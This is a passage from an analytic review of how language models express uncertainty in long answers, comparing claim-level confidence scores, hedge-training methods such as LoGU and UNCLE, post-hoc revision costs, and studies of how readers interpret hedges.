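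Across more than 50 models, confidence scores separated right from wrong fairly well for whole lines but largely failed to do so for single items. A model may give a faulty line a low score without its scores showing which item is wrong. This is a problem for revision, because revising requires choosing between small claims.

Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite pattern in prose, where no sentence-level score exceeded 0.72 and claim-level scores did better. The two results may be compatible. A sentence in a biography often mixes unrelated facts, so comparing it with samples gives an unclear result, whereas the items in a line of a SALT answer belong to one calculation. SALT shows that models don't always rank small units well, but it doesn't measure how well they rank facts they recall about a person.

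SALT also helps answer a question from the section on revision about whether early errors cause later ones or merely occur in the same answers. Amit and colleagues changed items partway through an answer and let the model continue. At least on these tasks, corrupting the earlier text caused more errors later, and the overall correctness of that text mattered most. Longer answers also raised the error rate, but only up to a limit.

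### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Better prompts and more samples can't fix a score that doesn't measure correctness. In their position paper of May 2026, Chen, Da and colleagues argue that most confidence scores are a form of clustering, or grouping items by similarity without knowing the right answer. Semantic entropy explicitly groups replies with the same meaning. Graph methods cluster indirectly, since some of them estimate how many separate meanings the replies contain. Clustering can show that replies are similar but not that they are correct, so a mistake repeated in every sample gets a high confidence score.

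They extend the argument to P(True) with a plot of Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states, in which answers with high and low P(True) scores form separate groups. This is less convincing, because the model computes P(True) from those hidden states. One would expect separate groups even if the scores didn't predict which answers are correct.

Agreement scores get respectable AUROCs, which could suggest that agreement is a good enough stand-in for truth. Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate an average, and that agreement fails on confident falsehoods, the errors a reader is least likely to question. The human-checked claims from the SpanUQ study give an estimate of how common those errors are. About 91 of the 372 errors, or 24%, had labels below 0.2, meaning that fewer than a fifth of the samples that took a position contradicted them. These errors looked safe even with 20 samples and a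 strong judge. The other three quarters drew more disagreement, so agreement is still useful for finding errors.

The missing quarter matters more in some uses than in others. Chen and colleagues want researchers to treat a score as an alarm and report how many errors it catches when limited to flagging fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. When SpanUQ removed 20% of claims, it flagged 196 of the 1,628 true ones, or 12%. That rate would make it a poor alarm for a hospital, but it does less damage in a pipeline that replaces "1887" with "the 1880s", where a false alarm removes a little detail.

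A score that reports only the model's confidence isn't enough for revision, because the reader wants to know whether Roke was born in 1887. This is a problem for another reply, familiar from the debate over faithful calibration, that a score should report only that confidence.

Chen and colleagues doubt that the problem will shrink as models improve, as some people expect, because training on human preferences can reward an authoritative tone. The results above partly support this view. Reasoning made the models in SALT more accurate but worse at ranking their errors, and in Bouchard and colleagues' biographies the two most accurate models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the lowest AUROCs. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and the pattern did not appear in science and geography.

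The best reply is to train the score on whether claims are true. Chen and colleagues exempt methods that do this from their criticism. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Shin (2026) describes one such method, by Jiatong Han and colleagues. A language model splits answers into claims, and an automatic fact-checker labels each claim using sources such as Wikipedia or web search. A probe then learns to predict the label from the claim's hidden state, so the fact-checker is needed only for training. These labels mark a repeated falsehood as false, even though SpanUQ's labels would record it as certain, so the probe has a chance to learn what such claims have in common.

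In Zhang and colleagues' human test, SpanUQ caught fewer errors overall than the agreement labels it was trained on, which doesn't support their hope that even a probe trained this way might detect repeated errors. Probes trained on checked facts have done better. Prasad and colleagues' detector for Gemma caught 56% of false claims, about the same share as SpanUQ, but 85% of the claims it flagged were false, compared with 51% for SpanUQ. The two tests used different models, prompts and judges, so the difference in training labels may explain only part of that gap.

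Han and colleagues' probe can also use the hidden states of a separate, smaller model that processes the claim, instead of those of the model that wrote it. In principle, an operator could then score text from a closed model. But the smaller model's hidden states can reflect only its own processing of the claim, not any uncertainty in the original model during writing.

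## What the direct comparisons show

Researchers who train models to hedge mostly compare them with untrained models or other trained ones, and researchers who revise answers mostly compare one kind of revision with another. In an appendix to the LoGU paper, Yang and colleagues compared training and revision directly by applying each to the same model. Training performed much better, but much of the difference comes from how they set up the revision.

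### Hedging the lowest-scoring tenth

They took answers by Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and scored every claim with either P(True) or semantic entropy. For each score, they ranked the claims across a whole dataset and had GPT-4 rewrite the least confident 10% to express doubt. Because the claims are pooled, an obscure person's biography can receive more hedges than a famous person's. They compared the revised answers with those of their own models, trained with supervised fine-tuning alone (the first stage) or with DPO as well (both stages).

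| Method | Biographies, FA | Biographies, UA | LongFact, FA | LongFact, UA | WildHallu, FA | WildHallu, UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 38.8% | – | 86.2% | – | 71.5% | – |
| P(True), 10% hedged | 45.1% | 72.6% | 87.4% | 26.8% | 73.8% | 44.2% |
| Semantic entropy, 10% hedged | 41.7% | 83.1% | 88.4% | 36.3% | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| Trained, first stage | 54.5% | 77.1% | 88.6% | 43.5% | 79.2% | 51.1% |
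| Trained, both stages | 65.4% | 80.7% | 91.3% | 54.6% | 84.4% | 61.8% |

Yang and colleagues write that the fully trained model had higher factual accuracy (FA) and uncertain accuracy (UA) than both scores on all three datasets. Their table contradicts this in one case, UA on biographies, where semantic entropy reached 83.1% and the trained model 80.7%. Semantic entropy also had a higher UA than the first-stage model on biographies and WildHallu.

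UA is an approximation, because it depends on the model's replies to short questions about the hedged facts. The paper doesn't explain how it treats a reply of "I am not sure". If that counts as a wrong answer, the hedges of a model trained to hedge can look justified just because the model also hedges on the short questions. Semantic entropy may have an advantage too, because it often relies on replies to the same kind of short question.

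GPT-4o both checked the claims for the training data and graded the final answers, so the trained model could learn patterns in GPT-4o's judgments, including its mistakes. P(True) and semantic entropy used no fact-checking, so they lacked this possible advantage.

### The most that a 10% cut could achieve

Yang and colleagues suggest that revision did badly because the scores are inaccurate on long text. But the 10% rule would have held back even a perfect score. Let *a* be the original accuracy, *r* the share of claims that GPT-4 hedges, and *p* the share of those hedged claims that were wrong. Hedging takes r(1 − p) correct claims out of the count and leaves 1 − r claims stated outright, so:

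new FA = (a − r(1 − p)) / (1 − r)

In the best case, every hedged claim is false, so p = 1 and the formula reduces to a / (1 − r). Edith Roke's biography has seven correct claims out of ten, so hedging one claim can raise its FA to at most 7/9, or 78%.

| | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FA | 38.8% | 86.2% | 71.5% |
| Highest possible FA with 10% hedged | 43.1% | 95.8% | 79.4% |
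| FA after both stages of training | 65.4% | 91.3% | 84.4% |
| Smallest share to hedge to match training | 41% | 6% | 15% |

On biographies, about 61 of every 100 claims were false. Hedging ten of those false claims would still leave 51 among the other 90 claims. The trained model's FA was above the limit on biographies and WildHallu, so no ranking of the claims could have matched it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the scores on those two datasets.

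On LongFact, by contrast, the uncertainty scores limited the result. A perfect ranking of the claims would have comfortably beaten the trained model, but semantic entropy gained only 2.2 of the 9.6 points available.

The formula can also be solved for the share of hedged claims that must have been wrong to produce the reported FA. For semantic entropy, this share is 87% on biographies, 34% on LongFact and 46% on WildHallu. Choosing claims at random would have given 61%, 14% and 29%, so the score was clearly informative on all three datasets. The calculated shares are fairly close to the UA figures of 83%, 36% and 53%, which come from a separate procedure.

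To match training, semantic entropy would have to hedge about half the claims in the biographies, a fifth on LongFact and 43% on WildHallu, even if it kept that precision as it hedged more claims. The real shares would be higher, because it tends to catch the most obvious errors first.

P(True)'s reported FA of 45.1% on biographies is two points above the formula's limit. Reaching 45.1% would require at least 14% of the original claims to drop out of the count. GPT-4 may have changed or removed other claims while rewriting, or the second round of claim extraction may have split the text differently. Ties in the scores could also have pushed the hedged share above 10%. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy, and a two-point error is large compared with the gains from either score.

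### What training gave up

Yang and colleagues also counted the claims in an average answer, which makes it possible to estimate how much correct information each method kept. In the table below, the semantic entropy rows are estimates from that method's FA, assuming that GPT-4 hedged exactly 10% of the claims and changed nothing else.

| Dataset | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
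| Biographies | Original | 17.7 | 27.9 | – |
| Biographies | Semantic entropy (estimate) | 17.1 | 23.9 | 4.6 |
| Biographies | Trained, first stage | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| Biographies | Trained, both stages | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | Original | 28.4 | 4.6 | – |
| LongFact | Semantic entropy (estimate) | 26.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| LongFact | Trained, first stage | 24.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| LongFact | Trained, both stages | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
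| WildHallu | Original | 20.8 | 8.3 | – |
| WildHallu | Semantic entropy (estimate) | 19.2 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| WildHallu | Trained, first stage | 21.9 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| WildHallu | Trained, both stages | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The evidence for training is strongest on WildHallu. The fully trained model's answers contained about as many correct facts as the revised answers and half as many errors. After only the first stage of training, the model's answers contained more correct facts than before training, partly because they were longer.

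On LongFact, revision did about as well as the first stage of training, with one more correct claim per answer and almost the same number of errors. The second stage removed another error but also three correct claims. Over both stages, the model lost 6.6 correct claims per answer and only 2.5 wrong ones, which many readers would consider a bad tradeoff.

Biographies lost nearly a third of their correct claims, from 17.7 to 12.3, while wrong claims fell by 21. Only six hedges appeared in their place, so the trained model mostly learned to leave claims out. Yang and colleagues conclude that training preserves the overall information content, which fits WildHallu but not biographies.

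These counts also set a target for revision. To equal the trained model, a score would have to catch 77% of the errors while losing 31% of the correct claims on biographies, and 58% and 9% on WildHallu. Stronger scores have come close to both targets on other models. The filter that Bouchard and colleagues applied to Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies caught about 82% of the errors and lost about 38% of the correct claims, and SpanUQ's figures for Qwen3-14B were 55% and 12%. Different models make different mistakes, so these results don't prove that revision could have matched training on Mistral, but they suggest that a better score and a freely chosen threshold would have made the gap much smaller.

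### Asking the model to revise itself

The main LoGU experiments include a cheaper form of revision called Self-Refine. The model writes an answer, then receives it back with an instruction to express doubt about anything it is unsure of. It gets no confidence scores. FA barely moved:

| Model | Version | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 38.8% | 86.2% | 71.5% |
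| Mistral-7B | Self-Refine | 38.3% | 86.2% | 72.4% |
| Llama3-8B | Original | 51.9% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama3-8B | Self-Refine | 51.8% | 85.0% | 77.0% |

The hedges in the biographies were also badly placed. Only 57% of Mistral's hedges were on facts it got wrong when asked, although 61% of all its claims were wrong. It would probably have done no worse by hedging at random. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 41% and 48%.

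The prompt may have made self-revision perform worse. It contains one worked example, about the Mexican drug trafficker Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, in which the "refined" version drops his birth date and birthplace without comment and restates the rest without expressing any doubt. A small model that imitates this example would learn to paraphrase. Self-revision was much more competitive when Goren and colleagues tried it with a different prompt and mostly larger models.

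Telling Mistral to express uncertainty in its first draft worked better than asking it to revise. Without any scoring, this gave FAs of 43.6%, 88.5% and 75.4%, slightly above semantic entropy on every dataset. But the FA and error counts imply that its LongFact answers contained only about 14 correct claims, half the original number, while semantic entropy kept about 26 at nearly the same FA.

### When the model can't choose its facts

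A model that writes a biography can leave out the subject's birth year. UNCLE, the 2025 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, makes this harder because its prompts list the facts to cover. The subjects are people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and the correct answers come from Wikidata.

Two rates describe the long answers: how many of the facts a model knows it states correctly, and how many unknown facts it hedges. Expression accuracy combines them:

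expression accuracy = (known facts stated correctly + unknown facts hedged) / all facts

The counts below follow from the published rates, which imply that Llama3-8B had learned about 62 of every 100 facts and Mistral-7B about 58. The models trained on long answers used almost the same training method as LoGU, and the mixed version added short questions to the training data.

| Model | Method | Known facts stated correctly, per 100 facts | Unknown facts hedged, per 100 facts | FA |
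|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Told to hedge | 50.3 | 0.4 | 58.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Self-Refine | 45.1 | 4.8 | 53.8% |
| Llama3-8B | Trained on long answers | 35.5 | 15.6 | 51.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Trained on both kinds | 40.5 | 13.1 | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Told to hedge | 46.0 | 0.9 | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Self-Refine | 44.5 | 3.6 | 41.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Trained on long answers | 36.3 | 15.8 | 53.3% |
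| Mistral-7B | Trained on both kinds | 35.7 | 18.0 | 56.9% |

(Mistral's Self-Refine row is less reliable than the others, because its published expression accuracy of 42.5% doesn't match its two component rates, which imply about 48%.)

Training on long answers made Llama3-8B hedge 15 more unknown facts per hundred but state 15 fewer known facts correctly. Mistral also hedged 15 more unknown facts, but stated only 10 fewer known facts correctly. FA fell by more than six points for Llama and did not improve much for Mistral. On LoGU's open-ended biographies, similar training had raised FA by about 20 points for Llama and 27 for Mistral. The most likely explanation is that much of that earlier gain came from the models choosing safer things to say, which a fixed list prevents.

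UNCLE may underrate training. It counts a fact as known if the model gets it right once in five tries, so hedging on a fact the model usually gets wrong counts as a failure. The training data also came from other datasets, and the answer key can be narrow. For the film *V for Vendetta*, the key lists only "video on demand" as the distribution format, so the grader might reject an answer that mentions cinemas.

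Yang and colleagues note that the benchmark would also suit confidence scores computed after the answer, but they leave that to future work, so Self-Refine is the only kind of revision they tested.

### Comparisons from 2026

More recent work has improved the trained methods but has not compared them with a strong reviser. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, train a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to write its answer from the reliable steps. To make the training data, they fact-check each step with web searches, then have GPT-5 edit the original answer to remove or weaken whatever came from unreliable steps.

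In a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-5's edits raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the edited answers added nothing new. The edits were guided by fact-checking, which a confidence score can only approximate, so the result shows how much an editor can achieve with good information about which parts are wrong.

The trained models work without the fact-checks. Luo and colleagues grade them with a score that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target for each subject. Averaged over five benchmarks, training raised this score from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The best reinforcement learning baselines reached 69.2 and 68.1. Models that refused whole questions when unsure scored far lower, at 44.2 and 24.2, but refusing a whole question is much cruder than revising single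 claims.

Two partial versions help to show where the gain came from:

| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Reliability labels with the original answers | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| Edited answers without labels | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Reliability labels with edited answers | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Training on edited answers alone produced 40% of the improvement for Qwen and 61% for Llama. Labels helped most when the training answers were also edited to follow them. The missing test is to have software remove whatever the model trained only on labels marks as unreliable. That would show whether the model also has to learn to edit, or only to judge what is unreliable.

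Training also shortened the Qwen models' final answers by 56% to 63%. The score limits the reward for brevity, but once an answer reaches the target number of supported claims, removing additional correct claims doesn't lower its score.

Liu and Wang come closer to a fair comparison by varying CURE's threshold from 0 to 0.8. But they don't apply a threshold to the untrained model, even though its scores ranked the claims in biographies slightly better than CURE's did. In the main results, they filter only CURE's answers, so some of its reported advantage may come from filtering.

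One same-model comparison favors revision over training, the opposite of LoGU's result. In tests by Prasad and colleagues, inserting repairs into untrained Gemma's answers reduced false claims about three times as much as training alone did (31% against 10%). However, the training rewarded good repairs, so the 10% reduction was a side effect and underestimates what training for accuracy could do. The reviser also used probes, which gave it much better information than P(True) provides.

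All these trained models are small, with 14 billion parameters at most. A stronger model starts with fewer errors, so hedging a fixed share of its claims can cover a larger proportion of them. If 90% of its claims are correct, hedging the right 10% would leave no false claim unhedged, and the number missed would depend on how well the claims are ranked. Results from Mistral's biographies, where most claims were false, can't settle the question for such a model.

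### What a fair test would need

The test should start from one recent open model and compare four sets of answers to the same prompts: the model's original answers, revised versions of those answers, the model's answers after training, and revised versions of the trained model's answers. The fourth set matters because training may remove the same errors that are easy to detect by scoring. If so, revision would add little to a trained model, even if it works well on an untrained one.

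Both methods should have the same information. LoGU's training used fact-checked claims, so the score-and-revise method should also get the fact-checking labels, to train a probe and set a threshold. It should also use a strong scoring method that needs no labels, such as agreement across samples. A grader that was not used in training should judge all the answers.

Researchers should then vary the threshold over its full range and plot risk against coverage for each method. They can do the same for a trained model that prints confidence scores. To get a curve for a model that only hedges, they need to train it several times with different penalties for false or doubtful claims. They should compare methods at equal coverage and count a correct fact as lost if the model hedges it, deletes it or never mentions it.

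The test needs both open-ended prompts, which show which facts a model includes, and a list like UNCLE's, which shows how the model handles difficult facts it can't leave out. It should also include iterative tagging, an exercise that Zhang and colleagues designed for LoVeC. Every method scores the same fixed text, sentence by sentence, so differences in writing can't affect the result. Scoring single claims this way, instead of whole sentences, would show whether training had improved the model's judgement of its claims or only its choice of what to say.

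The costs belong in the same comparison:

total cost = preparation + number of answers × cost per answer

Preparation includes fact-checking, training runs and any labels for the threshold. The work for each answer includes drafting it, splitting it into claims, scoring them and rewriting. Bouchard and colleagues count the final rewrite as only one extra generation once the claims have scores, but a fair total also includes the samples and checks that produced those scores. They find that five samples are typically enough for agreement scores, so a test that uses twenty should also include results with five.

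The margin of error should come from resampling whole answers, since the claims within one answer aren't independent. A few hundred biographies may contain ten thousand claims and still be too few to distinguish two methods whose error rates differ by one or two percentage points.

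## What revision costs and what readers get

The table shows how many model calls it takes to revise an example answer with each of three kinds of confidence score. The answer has 30 claims, ten of which score below the threshold. Agreement scores come from comparing every claim with five further answers. Stated confidence comes from one prompt that lists all the claims. The probe, like SpanUQ, finds the claims by itself.

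| Step | Agreement | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split it into claims | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score the claims | 155 | 1 | 0 |
| Write and score vaguer versions of ten claims | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Reassemble the text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 178 | 24 | 22 |

Deleting the ten claims would save 20 calls in every column. A model trained to hedge needs one call in all.

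These calls differ greatly in size, from a draft of hundreds of words to a check that may be a single verdict from a small NLI model. An operator could cut the 150 checks to five by checking all 30 claims against each sample in one prompt. But Goren and colleagues warn that a fact-checker may do worse when it handles several claims in one call, and the same could happen here. The table's counts are for a model that states its confidence in the vaguer versions, whichever score picked out the claims. In the biographies that Goren and colleagues tested, models wrote an average of 4.5 vaguer versions of each claim, so checking those versions against five samples instead would take about 225 calls rather than ten.

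Yang and colleagues' objection to post-hoc methods, that scoring adds a lot of computation to every answer, therefore applies mainly to sampling. With stated confidence or a probe, nearly all the extra computation comes from rewriting.

An operator who adds hedges may also want to check how confident the new text sounds. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared ways of scoring how confident hedged sentences sound. Having GPT-5 judge the answers to one benchmark cost $3.12 and took more than ten minutes. A small network trained on human ratings took 1.3 seconds and cost almost nothing. Its typical error against human scores was about 7 points out of 100, compared with 17 for GPT-5.

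### How long the reader waits

Many of these calls can run at the same time, so the delay is shorter than the totals suggest. Goren and colleagues measured the delay on ten biographies, using one A100 GPU and running the abstraction calls in parallel. They compared Selective Abstraction with having the model reason for longer before it answers.

| Model | Setting | Wrong claims | Coverage | Seconds |
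|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Low reasoning effort | 80.9% | 100% | 109 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High reasoning effort | 79.3% | 100% | 231 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low effort, revised at threshold 20 | 76.0% | 92.3% | 281 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low effort, revised at threshold 80 | 64.2% | 75.8% | 281 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low reasoning effort | 91.8% | 100% | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High reasoning effort | 80.1% | 100% | 89 |
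| gpt-oss-20b | Low effort, revised at threshold 20 | 80.0% | 62.7% | 80 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low effort, revised at threshold 80 | 63.9% | 35.9% | 80 |

Goren and colleagues conclude that revision takes about as long as extra reasoning and removes more errors. That holds for gpt-oss-120b, where longer reasoning barely helped. For gpt-oss-20b, it depends on the threshold. Longer reasoning cut the share of wrong claims to 80% without removing any information. Revision at a threshold of 20 reached the same 80% but removed more than a third of the information. Revision was clearly more accurate only at higher thresholds, which removed even more detail. They didn't test high reasoning effort followed by revision, and ten biographies are too few to establish small differences.

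The delay is the same at every threshold, which suggests that the software wrote vaguer versions of all the claims and selected among them afterwards. A deployed system could rewrite only the uncertain claims, which would save computing power but not much time, since the calls run in parallel.

The difference between 9 seconds and 80 matters a lot to someone chatting with a model, but much less for an encyclopedia entry or a report that a company prepares overnight.

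### The one-off cost of training

LoGU's two training stages took 92 and 115 minutes for Mistral-7B, and 103 and 63 minutes for Llama3-8B, on eight A100 GPUs. That comes to about 28 GPU-hours for Mistral and 22 for Llama.

Revising an answer by gpt-oss-20b added about 71 seconds on one such GPU. At that rate, revising roughly 1,400 answers would use up Mistral's 28 GPU-hours. The real number is probably several times higher, because a busy GPU processes many answers at once, but a popular chatbot would still pass it within a day.

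GPU time is the smaller part of the training cost, though. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o check every claim in the original answers and drew at most five training examples from each answer. The 29,160 LongFact examples for Mistral must therefore have come from at least 5,800 answers. With about 33 claims in each answer, GPT-4o had to check some 190,000 claims for that dataset alone. An operator who switches to a new base model would have to repeat much of this work, because LoGU builds its examples from the model's own mistakes.

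Revision also requires setup. The operator needs labelled answers to set a threshold for a target error rate, and must train a probe like SpanUQ separately for each model. Whether training a probe saves resources overall depends mostly on how many answers the operator expects to serve before replacing the model.

### What the final rewrite loses

AI judges found that nearly all the statements Selective Abstraction had selected survived the final rewrite. Goren and colleagues also compared the amount of information in the finished text with the amount in the selected statements. The ratio ranged from 95% for Qwen3-30B Thinking to 104% for gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that a figure above 100% may arise because splitting the finished text into claims again gives slightly different ones. The rewrite could also have added information. The AI judges wouldn't have caught an addition, because they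 only checked whether each selected statement appeared in the new text.

Training moves this step into data preparation, where a bad rewrite becomes an example for the model to imitate. In one LoGU training example, GPT-4o had to work a doubtful claim about a woman's former job into a biography, and wrote that "some say" she might have been a nurse. The doubt was about the model's knowledge, but the new wording implies that a rumour exists. The trained models also produce odd sentences, such as one in the final LoGU answer about Aegon the Conqueror that gives his birth year as 27 BC and also expresses uncertainty about when he was born.

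### Which answers people prefer

Yang and colleagues had three computer science graduates rate answers to 100 prompts for helpfulness and fluency, from 1 to 5. The answers came from the original Mistral-7B, from Mistral told to express uncertainty, and from two LoGU versions whose training examples capped hedges at 20% or 60% of the claims. The raters found the 20% version the most helpful and slightly less fluent than the original. The 60% version was noticeably worse on both. Raters said a hedge could itself be useful because it pointed to something important the model didn't know, such as a birth date.

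The 20% figure describes the training examples. Based on Yang and colleagues' counts, hedges made up 17% to 25% of the claims in that model's own answers, depending on the dataset.

This test shows less about ordinary readers than it seems to. The raters saw each answer with its correct, incorrect and uncertain claims marked in different colours, and their instructions tied helpfulness to the balance among the three. They were also told that admitting uncertainty is generally better than being wrong on a critical point. Under those instructions, raters should favour a model that makes fewer mistakes. Ordinary readers don't see the colours and may well prefer a fluent biography full of invented dates. The drop at 60% is more informative, because the raters found that much hedging unhelpful despite the same instructions.

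To test Selective Abstraction, Goren and colleagues showed 100 pairs of answers, one revised and one not, to GPT-5.6 Sol without saying which was which. The model judged each pair three times from the point of view of the person who had asked the question, and could look up two web pages to check facts.

| Model that wrote the answers | Preferred revised | Tie | Preferred original |
|---|---|---|---|
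| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 58 | 21 | 21 |

When GPT-5.2's revised answers lost to the originals, both versions were often equally correct, but the original was more specific or better organised. The revised answers won when abstraction had removed an important error. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the five models, so its answers had fewer errors to correct and more accurate detail to lose. A threshold that improves a weak model's answers may only make a stronger model's answers vaguer.

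The AI judge chose the revised answer in 17 of 25 pairs at a threshold of 90, compared with 12 of 25 at a threshold of 50. These results probably overstate how much people like vague answers, because a judge that can look things up will penalize false details that a person might not notice. Only one person checked the AI judge's verdicts, agreeing with 25 of the 30 they reviewed.

### How readers take a hedge

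Deletion and abstraction leave plain statements, but a hedge works only if readers take from it roughly the doubt that the score implies. People differ widely in how they read the same hedge. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of how confident 10,000 hedged sentences sounded. For each intended level of confidence, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ratings from people who had followed the instructions carefully. They then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that mean. This left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter of the total, whereas a normal distribution would have kept about two thirds.

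Only 1,622 of the sentences kept at least three of their five ratings. This isn't a clean measure of disagreement, because some of the discarded ratings were careless and some sentences may not have conveyed the level they were written for. The test contained only sentences on which people roughly agreed, which makes the small network look more accurate than it is.

How readers respond to hedges also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", then chose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer. The same people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged most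 in Japanese, but this did little to protect its readers, who seem to treat a Japanese hedge partly as politeness. Confident phrases persuaded 79% of readers in Japanese and 66% in English. A hedge list built from English ratings, like the one behind RALC, would need new ratings for each language.

Researchers draw opposite lessons from this variation. Yeh and colleagues want better-chosen hedges, because people reason poorly with numerical probabilities. Yang and colleagues prefer either stating a fact or simply admitting uncertainty, which they consider easier to understand than degrees of doubt. Abstraction avoids the problem by replacing an uncertain claim with a less specific one that needs no interpretation. Goren and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which Google's chatbot Bard generated the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet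 outside the solar system. Without the words "very first", the claim would have been true and nearly as informative.

A controlled experiment from 2026 suggests that hedges can help readers a great deal, provided they land on the right statements. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks it out and places it. The person can't see the board. The researchers showed 210 people in the United Kingdom the AI's messages and asked whether they would accept each move. Only 36% of the moves were correct. Each participant saw one version of the messages:

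| Version of the AI's messages | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

In the third version, the researchers used the answer key to put hedges on about half the wrong moves. Readers then rejected far more errors and only a few more correct moves. In the fourth, the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, and most of the benefit disappeared. When a correct move had a hedge, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%, though there were only 13 such moves. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. That change is too small to rely on, but it would make sense if readers took a missing hedge to mean a move was safe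 to accept.

The fourth version is close to a worst case, because the model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in the experiment, which is no better than chance. Good claim scores do much better, but about half the claims that SpanUQ flagged first were true. If readers discount a hedged truth as heavily as these participants did, hedging all the flagged claims could do as much harm as good. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do with a recorded move. They knew which piece they wanted, so they could check the move in a way that someone reading about a stranger's life can't check a claim.

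In a 2020 study cited by Poelitz and colleagues, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that showing people a system's confidence led them to follow it more when it was confident. This did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. Explaining the system's uncertainty does not seem to help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their own decisions was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty made no measurable difference.

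### When the reader needs the missing detail

Suppose a reader wants to find Edith Roke's birth certificate. Roke was born in 1884, but the model's answer says 1887, with low confidence. Redaction removes the year, so the reader has to look elsewhere but isn't misled. "I am not sure when Roke was born" has the same effect and also shows the reader that the year is missing. "Roke was probably born in 1887" sends the reader to the wrong year, although a careful reader would try the neighbouring years next. "Roke was born in the 1880s" is true and narrows the search to ten registers.

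People find it hard to ignore an answer once they can get one, which strengthens the case for leaving doubtful answers out. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer questions when they were unsure, but they did so far less often when AI advice was available. In one experiment with 310 people, all the advice was wrong, and the effect was the same. Putting money at stake did not restore their caution. The participants were answering questions rather than reading biographies, but readers may be similarly tempted to accept a wrong year with "probably" in front of it.

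But a specific claim is easier to check than a vague one. In the puzzle experiment, a precise description of the piece helped people reject wrong moves before the researchers added any hedges. Making a claim vaguer can remove the detail that would have exposed a mistake. It also hides the model's uncertainty, and Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. That is harmless if the vaguer claim is true, but a reader of "the 1880s" can't tell whether the model left out the year because of low confidence or because the answer didn't need it. For this reason, Goren and colleagues recommend that high-stakes uses include telling readers when a system has made a claim vaguer.

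Some vague claims are also useless. Goren and colleagues tried their method on a request for advice about a friend who had stopped replying after an argument. The original answer suggested that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or simply busy. At a threshold of 90, the method changed this to "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state". Abstraction works for dates and places because a decade or a county still answers the question. There may be no useful vaguer version of a medicine's dose or a court case's name, and openly admitting doubt serves the reader better.

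Another option is to leave the text alone and show the scores. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) tested six designs for displaying scores on an answer, and participants trusted the model more with any of the six than without. People who had trusted the plain answer most became more cautious, especially when the scores applied to single phrases, while sceptical readers became more trusting. Part of that shift could be regression to the mean, because extreme first ratings tend to be followed by milder ones. Higher trust also doesn't show that readers can pick out the errors. Still, showing the scores without revising the text keeps the doubtful detail for readers who want to check it.

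None of these experiments gave readers versions of the same answer with the doubtful claims deleted, hedged or made vaguer, then tested what they believed or did afterwards. Until someone runs such an experiment, the safest wording for a date or place is probably a vaguer claim with a hedge, such as "Roke was born in the 1880s, but I am not sure of the year." This gives the reader something true, shows what is missing and adds only a few words to the final rewrite.
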